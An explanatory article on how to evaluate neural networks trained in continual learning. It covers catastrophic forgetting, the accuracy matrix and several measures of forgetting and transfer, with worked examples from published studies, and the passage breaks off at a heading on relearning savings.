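# Evaluating a neural network after continual learning: accuracy on old and new tasks, forgetting, and single scores

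## What has to be compared when a network is updated

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, engineers show it examples, measure its error on them (the loss), and move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. They repeat this many thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent. To find out what the network has learned, they test it on examples that were not used in training, called the test set. The share it gets right is its accuracy on that task.

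Unlike ordinary training, which assumes that all the data are available at once, continual learning trains a single network on a sequence of tasks or data sets, with little or no access to the earlier data once it has moved on. Each further round of training is an update, which turns an old model into a new one. The main attraction is avoiding the cost of full retraining. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) observe in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies tend to retrain their networks from scratch on old and new data together, at great expense, because training on the new data alone does not work. For large language models, the kind behind chatbots, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider full retraining impractical in *Beyond Static Models* when the model's knowledge must be refreshed often.

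Training a network on a new task can make it worse at tasks it learned earlier, and a test on the new task does not measure this loss. A model that scores 84% on the new task may have kept all its older skills or none of them, so anyone judging the update has to test it on the old tasks again too.

### Why training on new data overwrites old skills

When the training data contain only the new task, the loss measures only errors on that task. But the old task depends on the same weights, and each step that improves performance on the new task is likely to move them away from the values that suited the old one. In the 1980s this seemed a fairly minor problem. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

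In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later they were down to 1%, and by 15 trials the network could not do any of the old sums. People in comparable experiments with word pairs forget gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the network's forgetting catastrophic. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in network models of human memory. Catastrophic forgetting has since become the usual name for any large loss of performance on old tasks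 caused by training on new ones.

In the standard demonstration, the network that forgets the first task has enough capacity for both. It learns both when trained on a mix of examples from the two tasks, so van de Ven and colleagues rule out limited capacity as the explanation for the forgetting. Weights that work for both tasks exist, but training on one task after the other does not find them.

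*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms this, but also shows that capacity matters when a model is nearly full. The researchers trained a tiny language model (two million weights) on four digit exercises in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting them, and addition that keeps only the last three digits. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier exercises collapsed each time. When the model first generated its own examples of the earlier exercises, and the researchers mixed these into the new training, it forgot nothing. They also trained two other small models further on Spanish. One had previously seen about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and it improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had seen about 17,000 per weight and had little capacity left, so it got worse at English as it learned Spanish.

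Researchers call the tension between keeping what a network has learned (stability) and being able to learn something new (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network whose weights never change is perfectly stable but can't learn new tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as a trade-off in which too much of either harms the other. Marek and colleagues disagree that the conflict is inherent. They argue that it depends on whether the training objective includes anything that preserves the old behaviour and whether the model has spare capacity. Their experiments support this for models of up to about a billion weights. On either view, an update can fail by forgetting old tasks or by not learning new ones, so an evaluation has to measure both.

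### Better than what?

Whether an updated network has improved depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are common, and a network can do well in one and badly in another.

The most natural baseline for an updated network is the old model just before the update. Another is a single model trained on the data of all the tasks together (joint training). Comparing the updated network with this model shows how much accuracy was lost by learning the tasks one at a time. A third baseline is a set of separate models, one per task. These cannot interfere with each other, so if they do better than the shared network, it is hard to see why the tasks should share a network.

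*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) compares several ways of training on 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each task and five passes over each task's data. One network trained on the tasks in sequence ended with a mean accuracy of 43%. The same network trained on all the data in shuffled order reached 89%. Twenty small networks, one per task and each with a twentieth of the hidden units, reached 67%. The paper's own method, which stores some old examples and corrects any weight change that would raise the loss on them, also reached 89%. On these tasks, sequential training with this method therefore matched joint training and beat separate networks, but the comparison favoured sharing because the separate networks were tiny and rotated digits have a lot in common.

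In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes. Plain sequential training gave 61.4% accuracy, joint training 78.8%, and separate networks that together had the same number of weights as the single network 76.8%. Eight methods designed to reduce forgetting all beat plain sequential training, several of them by around 15 percentage points, but only two beat the separate networks, with 78.6% and 79.1%. The usual comparison with plain sequential training is therefore too easy a test, as the study argues, at least where separate networks are a real option.

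Research papers mostly compare training methods, so they need joint and separate training as baselines. Someone deciding whether to replace a working model needs to compare the replacement with that model on the tasks that matter. If joint training was never feasible, falling short of it is no reason to reject the replacement. The replacement could also outperform plain sequential training and still be worse than the current model on those tasks, so that result alone doesn't justify adopting it.

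### Whether the network knows which task it faces

A system can use separate networks only if something tells it which one to use. Van de Ven and colleagues base their classification of continual learning on this point, and most later work has adopted their classification.

In task-incremental learning, the network always has information about which task it is performing. An example is learning several musical instruments, where it is normally clear which one to play. In domain-incremental learning, the problem and the possible answers stay the same while the circumstances change, as when a system learns to drive in different kinds of weather. The network may not have information about which circumstances apply. In class-incremental learning, the network has to distinguish a growing number of classes, including classes that never appeared together in training. For example, it might learn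 about cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, then have to tell a cat from a cow.

The setting makes an enormous difference to the results. Split MNIST is a toy problem that divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one pair after another. In the task-incremental version it knows the pair and chooses between two digits. In the domain-incremental version it also chooses between two answers (which of the two positions in its pair the digit holds) but does not know the pair. In the class-incremental version it has to name the digit out of all ten. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same sequence all three ways, with these final accuracies in percent:

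| Setting | Trained in sequence | Trained on all data together |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 98.2 |

The 19.9 is about what one would get from a network that is always right on the last pair and always wrong on the other four. The 60.1 is close to what one would get from perfect answers on the last pair and coin tosses on the rest. (Other mixtures would give the same averages, so this is only a plausible reading.)

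A fall in accuracy on an old task is clear evidence of forgetting only if the test question has stayed the same. In class-incremental learning, questions about old classes get harder as new classes arrive, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey of methods for image classification, points out that the resulting drop would wrongly count as forgetting, and the survey therefore uses average accuracy as its main measure. In the joint-training results on CIFAR-100, the network scored 78.8% when it knew which ten classes to choose from and 49.8% when it had to choose among all 100. Because all the data was available throughout, none of this 29-point difference can be due to forgetting.

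### The accuracy matrix

Before 2017 most papers on learning a sequence of tasks reported nothing except the average performance across all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made this complaint and proposed a fuller record. After the network finishes each task, one tests it on every task in the sequence, including those it has not reached yet. The results go into a table, the accuracy matrix, whose entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in percent:

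| | Tested on task 1 | Tested on task 2 | Tested on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 12 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 94 | 88 | 14 |
| After training on task 3 | 78 | 66 | 84 |

Each row is one model. The bottom row is the current model, and the row above it is the model it replaced. Each column shows the accuracy on one task over time. The diagonal (90, 88, 84) shows the accuracy on each task immediately after the network trained on it. Entries below the diagonal are for old tasks, and entries above it are for tasks the network has not trained on yet. If each task has ten possible answers, the 12, 10 and 14 in the upper right are close to what guessing would give.

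The first column shows that accuracy on an old task can also rise. Training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 90 to 94, presumably because the tasks have something in common, and training on task 3 then lowered it to 78. Subtracting the middle row from the bottom row gives the effect of the latest update. Accuracy fell by 16 points on task 1 and 22 on task 2, and rose by 70 on task 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each task matters to the model's users, which the matrix does not show.

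Real columns can be less smooth than the invented ones. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way for each of 20 tasks and trained a network with no protection against forgetting. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 78.4% to 73.7%, 65.6% and 52.5% as it learned three more tasks. After the fifth task it rose to 62.7%, without further training on the first task, and after the nineteenth it was 45.1%. Retesting the first task only once, after the fourth task, would have suggested more forgetting than retesting it only once after the fifth. Testing more often than once per task adds rows to the matrix and turns each column into a learning curve.

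If a model already has many skills when the sequence begins, the matrix needs an extra row at the top for its accuracy before any update. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) updated each of three language models, of about a billion weights or fewer, on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions, and doing arithmetic. They tested each model on all three tasks before the first update and after every update. Without the extra row, one cannot tell how much of the accuracy on a newly trained task came from the update, since the model may already have been fairly good at it.

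### Three averages from one matrix

Even a small matrix has too many numbers for a quick comparison of two methods, so papers summarise it. Three summaries concern the level of accuracy. (Others concern its change over time, notably backward transfer and the forgetting measure, and composite scores then merge several measures into one number.)

Average accuracy is the mean of the row for the current model. After k tasks,

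A(k) = [R(k,1) + R(k,2) + … + R(k,k)] / k.

In the example, the final value is (78 + 66 + 84) / 3 = 76.0. This is the figure to use for judging the current model across everything it has learned, if all the tasks matter equally.

The second condition often fails. When tasks differ in size, some papers weight each task by its number of classes, as *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) does. If task 2 had 50 classes and the other two had 10 each, the weighted average in the example would be 70.3 instead of 76.0.

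Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, (90 + 88 + 84) / 3 = 87.3. It measures how well the network performs on each task right after training on it, regardless of later changes. *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (2023) uses it as the measure of plasticity and credits it to 2018 work by Riemer and colleagues. A model with prior skills may already do fairly well on a task before training on it, so Paula and colleagues also report the gain on each task from just before its training to just after. In the example, the gain is 76 points for task 2 and 70 for task 3.

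Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the running averages A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on. In the example these are 90, (94 + 88) / 2 = 91, and 76, and their mean is 85.7. Wang and colleagues describe average accuracy as current performance and average incremental accuracy as a measure that also reflects past performance. Average incremental accuracy suits a network that people use throughout the sequence, since each version was in use for a while.

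The same matrix gives an average accuracy of 76.0, a learning accuracy of 87.3 and an average incremental accuracy of 85.7. Average accuracy and learning accuracy share the entry for task 3 and differ only on the old tasks, where accuracy fell from 90 to 78 on task 1 and from 88 to 66 on task 2. These losses total 34 points, or 11.3 points when averaged over the three tasks, which is the gap between the two scores. Average incremental accuracy is higher than average accuracy because two of its three terms were measured before these losses.

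It also weights the tasks very unequally. Task 1 enters all three running averages and makes up the whole of the first, so it accounts for 61% of the final figure, compared with 28% for task 2 and 11% for task 3. I would be wary of using this figure to decide whether the latest model should replace the one before it, because the newest task has so little weight.

Average accuracy can also hide the difference between forgetting an old task and failing to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two models trained on two tasks in sequence. A fully plastic model ends with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and a fully rigid model ends with 100% and 0%. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. If both reached 100% on the first task after training on it, their average incremental accuracy is also the same, at 75%. Their learning accuracy differs, at 100% for the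 plastic model and 50% for the rigid one, but this measure favors the model that forgot the first task completely and does not show how much it forgot.

The average also depends on which tasks it includes. In the example, the running average falls from 91 to 76 with the third update, but the 91 covers two tasks and the 76 covers three. The update raises the average over all three tasks from 65.3 to 76.0 and lowers the average over the two old tasks from 91 to 72. According to van de Ven and colleagues, papers usually average over the tasks trained so far and sometimes over all the tasks in the sequence. Either is fine for comparing two methods at the same point, but a comparison between a model and its predecessor should use the same set of tasks for both.

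All three averages are still in regular use, though not always under the same names:

| Quantity | Entries used | Value in the example | Other names in papers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Bottom row | 76.0 | Mean Final Accuracy |
| Learning accuracy | Diagonal | 87.3 | Mean Fine-tune Accuracy |
| Average incremental accuracy | Running averages of all rows | 85.7 | Averaged Anytime Accuracy, Mean Average Accuracy |

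*From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) and *Hyper-LLaVA* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, report all three side by side. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports the whole matrix, including accuracy on tasks the network has not yet been trained on, and calculates average accuracy from the last row.

The choice of measure can change how large an advance appears. In *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a method modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. On a set of photographs of bird species, their method led the strongest competitor by 12.6% on the average over the whole course of learning and by 24.6% on the final average.

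## Forgetting and transfer measured as changes in task accuracy

Averages of this kind measure how accurate a network is. To measure how further training changed its accuracy on an old task, researchers subtract an earlier entry in that task's column of the accuracy matrix from a later one. They disagree about which earlier entry to use and how to average the differences, so one matrix can give several figures for forgetting.

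### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the accuracy on each old task at the end of the sequence and subtract the accuracy just after the network trained on that task. For T tasks, backward transfer is the mean of these changes:

BWT = {[R(T,1) − R(1,1)] + [R(T,2) − R(2,2)] + … + [R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)]} / (T − 1).

The average excludes the last task because no training came after it. Backward transfer is negative if later training lowered accuracy on the old tasks on average, and positive if later training raised it. In the three-task example, backward transfer is [(78 − 90) + (66 − 88)] / 2 = −17 points.

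Forward transfer is about tasks the network has not trained on yet. It uses the accuracy on each task just before training on it begins, minus b, the accuracy of the network with random weights before any training at all:

FWT = {[R(1,2) − b(2)] + [R(2,3) − b(3)] + … + [R(T−1,T) − b(T)]} / (T − 1).

If b is 10 for every task in the example, as it would be when guessing among ten answers, forward transfer is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points. Real values are often this small. In the experiment with 20 differently scrambled sets of digits, plain sequential training had a forward transfer of less than one point, because learning one scrambling doesn't help with the next. In class-incremental learning, a network that has never seen a horse has not learned to answer "horse", even if it has learned a lot about other animals.

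Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, changed the forward transfer formula to avoid negative values. They do not subtract b, and they average all the entries above the diagonal. In the example this gives (12 + 10 + 14) / 3 = 12, most of which comes from guessing. They tested five ways of training on CIFAR-100, with ten new classes at a time, and all five had a forward transfer of exactly 0.1000, the chance level for ten classes. A reader who did not know that the formula includes chance accuracy might mistake this for modest success.

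### Which earlier accuracy to compare with

Accuracy on an old task sometimes rises before it falls, as it did on task 1 in the example (90, then 94, then 78). Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore measure the loss from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task. After training on task k, the forgetting of an earlier task j is

f(j) = max[R(1,j), R(2,j), …, R(k−1,j)] − R(k,j),

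and the forgetting measure is the mean of f(j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. In the example, it is [(94 − 78) + (88 − 66)] / 2 = 19 points, and positive values now mean forgetting. The forgetting measure is never smaller than backward transfer with its sign reversed, because the accuracy just after training is one of the values over which it takes the maximum. Here the two differ by 2 points, which is the 4-point rise on task 1 spread over two old tasks.

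Chaudhry and colleagues argue for measuring forgetting from a task's best accuracy, using the example of a task whose accuracy is 0.7 just after training and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the network learns three more tasks. The drop is 0.3 from the best value and 0.2 from the first. They object that the 0.2 does not reflect the improvement along the way. The 0.3 does not reflect it either, since a task that started at 0.8 and fell to 0.5 would get the same score. Both figures are needed to show that the task gained 0.1 before it lost 0.3.

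A third option is to compare each model with the one it replaced. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, define the stability of an update as the mean change it causes on the old tasks, and its plasticity as the change on the new task. (They keep the network's weights fixed and revise only its written instructions, but the definitions work equally well for further training.) By this definition, the last step in Chaudhry's case counts as a loss of only 0.1. In the three-task example, the third update has a stability of (−16 − 22) / 2 = −19 and a plasticity of 84 − 14 = 70. The loss of 19 matches the forgetting measure only because accuracy on both old tasks was at its highest just before this update.

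Comparison with the previous model is relevant when deciding whether to install a particular update, but it can miss a slow decline. Ten updates that each lower accuracy on an old task by 2 points may all look harmless, even though together they lower it by 20. The forgetting measure detects this decline, but it uses the best of many earlier results, which is partly luck. Suppose accuracy on a task varies randomly around 80, with a standard deviation of one point, and nothing is really forgotten. The best of 19 earlier results will be nearly two points above 80 on average, so the measure will show nearly two points of forgetting, and more in longer sequences.

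### Averaging over the whole sequence

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition of backward transfer uses only the final model. If people use the network throughout the sequence, accuracy losses at intermediate stages also matter, and several papers include them. The example has three changes to average, each measured from the accuracy just after training on that task: +4 on task 1 after the second update, −12 on task 1 after the third, and −22 on task 2 after the third.

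Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give all these changes equal weight. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, average within each stage first and then over the stages. In a study of robot control, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, average within each task first and then over the tasks, and they reverse the sign so that positive values mean forgetting. With negative values meaning forgetting throughout, the example gives:

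| How the changes are averaged | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | (−12 − 22) / 2 | −17 |
| All changes equally | (4 − 12 − 22) / 3 | −10 |
| Within each stage, then over stages | [4 + (−17)] / 2 | −6.5 |
| Within each task, then over tasks | [(4 − 12) / 2 + (−22)] / 2 | −13 |

The −6.5 is the mildest figure because the second stage has only one old task, so that task's 4-point rise gets half the weight in the average. All of these calculations are valid, but −6.5 in one paper and −17 in another may describe identical networks. Forgetting can therefore be compared safely across papers only if they use the same formula.

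The choice of measure can change which method ranks best. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) compared several optimizers, the rules that use the measured error to update the weights, on several measures of forgetting. The paper describes each measure as principled, yet reports that the ranking of the optimizers "varies wildly" between them.

### Scoring against a jointly trained model

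All the measures of forgetting so far compare a network with its own past, so they cannot show whether it learned the new tasks properly in the first place. For this, Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure they call intransigence. They train a reference model on the data of tasks 1 to k together, test it on task k, and subtract the accuracy that the continually trained network has on task k just after training on it:

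I(k) = (accuracy of the jointly trained model on task k) − R(k,k).

If a jointly trained model scored 89 on task 3 in the example, intransigence would be 89 − 84 = 5 points. Lower is better, and the value can be negative.

Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative intransigence as a sign that earlier tasks helped with the new one. In class-incremental learning, it may instead reflect a bias toward the newest classes. A network that has just trained on ten new classes tends to classify every input as one of those ten, so it can do better on the newest task than the jointly trained model, which has to choose among all the classes without that bias. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, a network with no protection against forgetting except a few stored examples had an apparently excellent intransigence of −0.3, but its final average accuracy was 12.9%.

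Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, also use joint training as the yardstick, but they divide by its accuracy where Chaudhry and colleagues subtract. Their three scores, written with the Greek letter omega, are averages over all stages from the second onwards:

- Ω_base is the accuracy on the first task, divided by the accuracy that a network trained on all the data at once has on that task.
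- Ω_new is the accuracy on each new task just after training on it, without any division.
- Ω_all is the accuracy on everything learned so far, divided by the same number as Ω_base.

Suppose the jointly trained network scores 92 on task 1 in the example. Then Ω_base is the mean of 94 and 78, divided by 92, or 0.93. Ω_new is the mean of 88 and 84, or 0.86. If the tasks have test sets of equal size, Ω_all is the mean of 91 and 76, divided by 92, or 0.91. The retention score of 0.93 does not reflect the 22-point loss on task 2, because Ω_base covers only the first task.

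Dividing by the accuracy of joint training makes it easier to compare results on data sets of different difficulty. In the experiments of Kemker and colleagues, joint training reached 62.1% on photographs of 200 bird species and 46.1% on 100 kinds of sound. An accuracy of 40% is therefore 64% of the joint-training accuracy on the birds and 87% on the sounds. But the ratio is useful only if joint training works. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) reports Ω_all for some small image-recognition networks that did no better than chance on one data set even when trained on all the data at once. Their Ω_all rose, but according to the study the rise is meaningless, since small random fluctuations are enough to beat a baseline at chance level.

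### Average accuracy already contains forgetting

Average accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer are tied together by simple arithmetic. Subtracting learning accuracy (LA, the mean of the diagonal) from average accuracy (the mean of the bottom row) gives

A(T) − LA = {[R(T,1) − R(1,1)] + … + [R(T,T) − R(T,T)]} / T.

The last bracket is zero. The others add up to (T − 1) times the backward transfer, by the definition of backward transfer. Hence

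average accuracy = learning accuracy + [(T − 1) / T] × backward transfer.

In the example, this is 87.3 + (2/3) × (−17) = 87.3 − 11.3 = 76.0, as it should be.

So average accuracy already includes the full effect of forgetting, and a composite score that subtracts a forgetting score from it counts the same loss twice. Any two of average accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer also determine the third. For plain training on the scrambled digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a final average accuracy of 60.2% and a backward transfer of −19.8 points. With 20 tasks, learning accuracy must have been 60.2 + 0.95 × 19.8 = 79.0%.

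The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt a rule of thumb in their paper, that when two models have similar average accuracy, the one with higher backward and forward transfer is preferable. If the averages are equal, the model with higher backward transfer must have had lower learning accuracy. For example, a second network could end at 76.0, like the one in the example above, but have forgotten nothing. Under the rule, the second network is preferable, even though its average learning accuracy was only 76.0, compared with 87.3 for the first. That might be the right choice if many more updates are planned and the first network is likely to keep losing accuracy on old tasks, but there is no obvious reason for it if training is finished.

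There is a version of the identity for a single update, which is closer to the decision that someone maintaining a model has to make. An update changes the average over all T tasks by

[plasticity + (T − 1) × stability] / T.

For the third update in the example, this is (70 − 2 × 19) / 3 = 10.7 points, which is the rise from 65.3 to 76.0 found earlier. The formula also shows how the balance shifts as old tasks accumulate. With two old tasks, a gain of 70 points on the new one outweighs a mean loss of up to 35 points on the others. With 19 old tasks, it outweighs a mean loss of only 3.7 points. (This assumes that all the tasks matter equally.)

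### Low forgetting in networks that learned little

A network can forget only what it has learned, so one that learns badly can easily get a low forgetting score. The 2017 results of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato on 20 sets of rotated digits include a clear example. The networks were tiny and the methods are old, so the comparison between methods is of historical interest, but the arithmetic still holds.

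Two of the methods in that comparison try to prevent forgetting. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), the paper's own method, uses stored examples from old tasks. Before each training step, GEM computes, for each old task, the direction of weight change that would reduce the loss on that task's examples. If the planned step is more than 90 degrees from any of these directions, GEM replaces it with the nearest step that is not. Losses on old tasks can still fall, so GEM allows positive backward transfer.

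The table below gives the results with a single pass over each task's data, in percent and percentage points. The first two columns come from the paper, and the third follows from the identity.

| Method | Backward transfer | Average accuracy | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | −8 | 53 | 61 |
| EWC | −19 | 55 | 73 |
| Separate small networks | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| GEM | +5 | 86 | 81 |

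EWC finished with slightly higher accuracy than plain training, which has no protection against forgetting, even though its backward transfer was more than twice as negative. It learned each task much better (73% against 61%) but lost more of that accuracy afterwards. Step size may partly explain this, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tuned each method separately, and the best step size for plain training was less than a third of the one for EWC. With smaller steps, a network forgets less of the old tasks but also learns less of the new ones in a single pass.

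The separate networks forget nothing by construction, but they end up 30 points behind GEM in accuracy.

With five passes over the data for each task instead of one, the plain network's learning accuracy rises from 61% to 81%, but its backward transfer drops to −40 and its final average accuracy falls ten points to 43%. GEM's average accuracy improves from 86% to 89%, even though its backward transfer falls from +5 to −2. Transfer falls because GEM learns each task better the first time, with learning accuracy up from 81% to 91%, which leaves less room for later improvement.

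In class-incremental learning, a method can score low on forgetting while learning new tasks very poorly. Chaudhry and colleagues tested Path Integral, which limits changes to important weights, on Split MNIST. Its forgetting was only 0.11, and its average accuracy was 57.6%. But its intransigence on the last pair of digits was 0.8, so just after training on the eights and nines it can have recognised no more than about 20% of them. The researchers then let the network keep ten examples of each earlier digit. Forgetting more than doubled, to 0.24, but intransigence fell to 0.05. Average accuracy rose to 78.7%, so choosing between the two versions by forgetting alone would have meant picking the less accurate version.

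Kemker and colleagues found something similar with GeppNet, a network that stores all its training data and replays it. On digits with scrambled pixels, GeppNet had the best retention of the six models they tested, with an Ω_base of 0.91 against 0.43 for an ordinary network. But its accuracy on new tasks just after training was only 24%, while the ordinary network's was almost 100%, so its overall score Ω_all was about half as high (0.36 against 0.70). When the task was to add new digits one at a time, GeppNet did much better than the ordinary network, with an Ω_all of 0.92 against 0.18. GeppNet can therefore learn new material in some settings, despite its low accuracy on new tasks in the first experiment.

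Before scoring a model's forgetting, researchers can check that it has learned something. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) trained language models on 15 bodies of text in turn, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare and program code. Each model first had to beat a baseline that predicts the next byte from the current one alone. The comparison model, a Transformer (the standard design for language models), failed this check when it had only 150,000 bytes of training data, so Atmuri and Bhogarajula discarded those runs and repeated the comparison with 3.8 million bytes. They measured performance in bits per byte, roughly how many bits a model needs to encode each character. Lower is better, so a positive backward transfer in their results means forgetting.

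With the larger amount of data, backward transfer was +2.25 bits per byte for the Transformer with EWC and +0.15 for Atmuri and Bhogarajula's own design, which is 93% less forgetting. They also say that their model is substantially less accurate than a Transformer on a single body of text. The check rules out a model that learned nothing, but not one that learned less. By the identity, the difference in backward transfer adds a gap of 2.10 × 14/15 = 1.96 bits per byte to the final average, so their design ends up ahead only if the Transformer's lead just after training on each text is smaller than that.

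### A model that learned more has more to lose

The opposite error is to mark down a good model because it had high accuracy to lose. A fall from 90% to 0% adds 90 points to a forgetting score and a fall from 40% to 0% adds 40, although both models have lost the skill entirely. Huihan Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with robots and proposed dividing each drop by the success rate just after training:

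normalised forgetting of task j = [R(j,j) − R(i,j)] / R(j,j), for each later stage i.

They average this ratio over the later stages and then over the tasks. Complete forgetting gives a ratio of 1, whatever the starting accuracy. For the final model in the three-task example, the ratios are 12/90 = 0.13 and 22/88 = 0.25.

Their experiments used simulated robot arms that learn ten household tasks in sequence, such as putting a book in a caddy or a mug in the microwave. Two of the models, GR00T N1.5 and Pi0, have about three billion weights and had previously trained on large collections of images, text and robot movements. BC-Transformer has about 15 million weights and mostly started from scratch. During each new task, the models also rehearsed stored samples from the earlier ones. With 100 samples per task, about 2% of the data, the results on the most varied set of tasks were:

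| Model | Success just after training | Mean drop afterwards | Drop as a share of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 61% |
| Pi0 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 39% |
| BC-Transformer | 0.40 | 0.38 | 95% |

The last column divides one average by the other, which only approximates the task-by-task calculation. GR00T forgot more than BC-Transformer in absolute terms, but much less relative to what each had learned. It still succeeded on old tasks about a third of the time, compared with about 2% for BC-Transformer. The normalised figure is clearly the better guide here. With only ten stored samples per task, both models lost around 90% of their initial success, though the absolute drops were 0.77 for GR00T and 0.34 for BC-Transformer.

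Normalising has drawbacks too. A fall from 4% to 2% counts as much as a fall from 90% to 45%, so noise on badly learned tasks can dominate the average. Tasks with no initial success have to be left out to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that fails at the hard tasks is judged only on the easy ones. The formula also works only if a model that has forgotten everything scores zero, which is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm but not for a multiple-choice test. On questions with two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a fall from 90% to 50% is complete forgetting, but the formula puts it at 0.44. Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores would fix that. According to Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, a forgetting ratio that Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2018 already uses the accuracy of an untrained network as its lower bound.

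Normalising also does not help with models that learn little and retain it. Huihan Liu and colleagues trained Pi0 with and without its earlier training, storing 1,000 samples per task. Averaged over three sets of tasks, both versions improved slightly on old tasks. The version trained from scratch had slightly higher backward transfer (+0.039 against +0.032) but a lower success rate (0.66 against 0.86). The researchers warn that low measured forgetting can simply reflect an inability to learn, and they report success rates alongside it.

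### Does forgetting less help with later tasks?

Forgetting may matter beyond the lost accuracy itself, because a network that keeps what it has learned might learn the next task faster. Average accuracy on the tasks so far would not measure this difference in speed.

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier studies by Hadsell and others in 2020 and Wołczyk and others in 2021 found that methods that reduce forgetting often make a network worse at learning new tasks. Those studies measured transfer to a new task by the accuracy after training on it. Chen and colleagues object that this accuracy depends both on how useful the knowledge from earlier tasks is and on how much the method restricts new learning. EWC, for example, limits how far the weights can move during the new task, so a poor result may be due to that limit even if the earlier knowledge was useful.

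They therefore measured forward transfer differently. After each task, they copied the network and froze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. They trained a new final layer on only 5 to 100 examples per class from the next task, then tested its accuracy. Higher accuracy means the existing features are more useful for the new task. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original network. This is closer to how people use large pretrained models, which they often adapt to tasks nobody had in mind during the original training.

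On six image-recognition sequences, methods that forgot less generally had higher forward transfer in this sense. For networks trained from scratch, the rank correlation between the two (1 would mean identical rankings) was around 0.9 on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and around 0.8 on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, split into 100. It was weaker elsewhere, and only 0.3 to 0.4 when each CIFAR-100 task contained one class from each of 20 broad categories. For pretrained networks on that sequence, with five examples per class, it was 0.16, indistinguishable from zero.

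These correlations do not establish that forgetting less improves later learning. Two of the methods that forgot least, multitask training and a meta-learning method called FOMAML, train again on all the data from earlier tasks each time they learn a new one. That extra training would reduce forgetting and could also produce better features, without either causing the other. A more convincing test would vary forgetting while holding the amount of old data fixed.

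The study found one exception among the pretrained networks. A method that trains the final layer first and then the rest forgot somewhat more of the new sequence than multitask training or FOMAML in some experiments, but had better forward transfer. Chen and colleagues traced this to the original training on ImageNet, because this method had preserved more of what the network learned there than the others had. The skills that helped with later tasks came partly from before the sequence began, and a forgetting score that starts with the first task of the sequence leaves them out.

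## Whether a skill is lost or only hard to retrieve

Chen and colleagues trained a new final layer to measure how useful a network's features were for its next task. The same kind of test on an old task can help show whether a network with poor accuracy has lost the skill. Accuracy on an old task can fall from 90% to 10% for at least three reasons. Later training may have overwritten the features that the task needs, so the information is gone. The features may still separate the old classes, but the output layer no longer turns them into the right answers (or, in a language model, the usual prompt no longer elicits those answers). Or the network may mistake old classes for new ones, for example by answering "lynx" for pictures of cats after it has learned to recognise lynxes.

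The accuracy matrix can look the same in all three cases, but the repairs differ. Lost features require retraining on old data, a faulty output layer may need only a small adjustment, and a network that confuses cats with lynxes needs to learn features that distinguish them.

### Relearning savings

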